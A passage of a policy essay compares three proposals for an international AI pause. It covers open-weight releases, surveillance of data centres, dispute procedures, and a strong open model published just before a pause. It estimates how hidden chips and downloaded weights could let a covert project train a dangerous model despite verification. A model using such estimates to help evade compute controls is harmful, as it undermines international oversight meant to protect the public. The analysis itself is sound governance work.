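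| New releases | Hosted models under a rising ceiling; no frontier weights | Models trained within the limits; no separate rule for weights | Only after the agency approves them |
| Publication of research | Companies must publish nearly everything | Prohibited research may not be published | Possible limits on more efficient methods |
| Who may inspect | American and Chinese auditors, and the public | American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body | An international agency and independent testers |

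### What open-weight users would lose

Supporters of open weights want a model that nobody else can switch off, which even Plan A's open research wouldn't give them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that Americans need more control over the technology they rely on. Startups, universities and public institutions can download an advanced model and adapt it without paying to train their own. Both companies profit when people run models, Nvidia by selling the chips and Microsoft by renting them out. But a hospital that has built its records system around a hosted model still has a problem if the provider withdraws it, as Anthropic's customers discovered when Fable 5 became unavailable in June.

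Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and calls new policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. This argument is strongest while countries are competing. An American lead would matter less under a verified deal with China, because neither side would be free to race ahead.

Open weights help scientists because a researcher who has them can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, while the provider of a hosted model may have changed or removed it. But weights alone don't show how a developer made the model. Brookings distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also disclose the training data and code. Plan A would publish most of what an ordinary open-weight release leaves out, but not the weights. Scientists would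 learn much more about training than they do now, but could study a frontier model only inside somebody else's data centre.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. It criticises treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has established how to release a model safely. A pause could use such tiers to leave small or specialised models open and keep the strongest ones hosted.

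### Surveillance, and other objections to the deal

The most serious objection to Plan A from supporters of open models is that it threatens privacy. To verify what data centres are doing, governments would get physical access to the traffic going in and out. If people came to use AI for business, engineering and politics, governments would be able to read nearly everything important. One critic of the plan compares this to giving the state access to every file on everyone's computer.

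Plan A includes some privacy protection. Providers could offer a service that stores no conversations, but only with models behind the frontier. They would have to keep records when people used AI for dangerous kinds of research or to build robots and chips. The scenario eventually caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, compared with 100 billion for use without this protection. The critic also points out that the plan includes an elaborate threat to keep countries in the deal but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy.

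The private share would be about one-millionth of the total, but it could still cover a lot of ordinary conversation. At the chip speed assumed in earlier sections, 100,000 H100s running a model with 100 billion weights could in theory generate 10,000 tokens a day for each of 3.5 billion people, though the real number would be several times lower. The objection is strongest for a future economy in which AI agents do most of the work, because the private share would not cover that.

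In a discussion of the criticism, someone pointed out that the US government can already obtain conversations with hosted models, and that few people run models at home. The critic replied that officials currently have to demand the records from a company and give a reason, while Plan A would give them access to the hardware. Private options may also protect people who don't use them, as encryption does. If many ordinary people use it, a government can't treat its use as suspicious, and anyone who comes under threat can switch to it.

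The critic's other main complaint is that Plan A leaves out much of what a deal normally contains. It describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing, but barely covers how they would settle a dispute over a particular training method. In the scenario, a majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power, decides. Governments might refuse to put their economies at risk without knowing how they would resolve such a dispute. The threat of destruction also works less well than it does with nuclear weapons, because radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree for months about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI than the other might also start the destruction for its own advantage.

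This last problem grows as people and businesses come to rely on the new data centres, because a government would lose more by destroying them and its rival may be less likely to believe the threat. The critic also doubts that China would accept such an intrusive deal, since it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in many other industries.

One of the plan's authors replied that the group would welcome a better decision procedure, but that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation. If China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more. On surveillance, the author argued that every alternative except a full shutdown would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would see less of what they did.

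The author then conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with far more private use, meaning it would still be better than the other proposals so far. Another commenter warned that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics. The author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

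The reply addressed privacy and misuse but didn't explain how the plan would handle covert projects that had frontier weights, which are the authors' main reason for the ban. The concession makes the most sense for models like today's. It is hard to see how it could hold for a model two months of research away from superintelligence.

### A strong open model appears the day before

All three proposals face a timing problem, because a company could publish the weights of a new model the day before a pause begins. Suppose the model is three months behind the frontier and as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights. By the time inspectors started work, people in dozens of countries would have copies.

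Under MIRI's draft, those people could keep the model, but most would need a monitored site to run it. The draft limits both the memory and the speed of unmonitored clusters, and this model slightly exceeds the memory limit even at four bits per weight. Someone could still run it by compressing it further or using slower ordinary memory, but a company could not serve many customers that way. The memory limit would not restrict a smaller model like gpt-oss-120b at all.

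The draft would also loosely restrict changes to the model. Anyone could train it further with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For a model with 100 billion weights, that is enough for about 17 billion tokens, more than three times as many as in the earlier distillation example. Inspectors could approve up to ten times more. These limits apply to a training run, so negotiators would need to specify whether several runs on the same model count together.

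Plan A's ban on releasing frontier weights would come a day too late to stop this model's release. But the plan's public-serving data centres run only approved models, so governments could refuse to approve this one. Hosting companies would then have to stop offering it, and few businesses would have enough chips of their own to run it. Governments could also approve the model and keep records of risky uses. Either way, governments would control what happened on the chips they had found.

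The hidden chips would be the main danger. For a country with two million AI chips, 1.5% is 30,000. If these were H100s, they could train the dangerous model in the earlier examples in about 16 months, or in about seven weeks if the downloaded model saved nine-tenths of the work. The group's estimate of more than ten years for a covert project would be much less reassuring after such a release.

MIRI's draft has the same weakness, since a country could hide chips under either agreement. Because the draft bans research, a covert project would get few new methods from outside, but its downloaded model would remain close to the best in existence for as long as the pause lasted. Under Plan A, the complying countries' models would move further ahead of the released weights, but the project could read about every new method and use what it learned to improve its own model.

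PauseAI's agency would never have had a chance to test the model. The model has more than a trillion weights, so it would clearly count as more powerful than GPT-4, and the agency could refuse to let companies offer it. Read literally, the proposal would also forbid almost any further training without approval, which makes it the strictest of the three on changes to models. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because people can fine-tune a small open model on a single computer. The proposal leaves open whether running a private copy would count as deployment.

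A release like this could be deliberate. Negotiations would take months, and a developer who expected a ban would have a strong incentive to publish first. Governments could weaken that incentive by announcing on the first day of talks that the eventual rules would apply to anything published from then on. They couldn't recall the copies, but a company that rushed out a model would know that nobody could lawfully host it for long.
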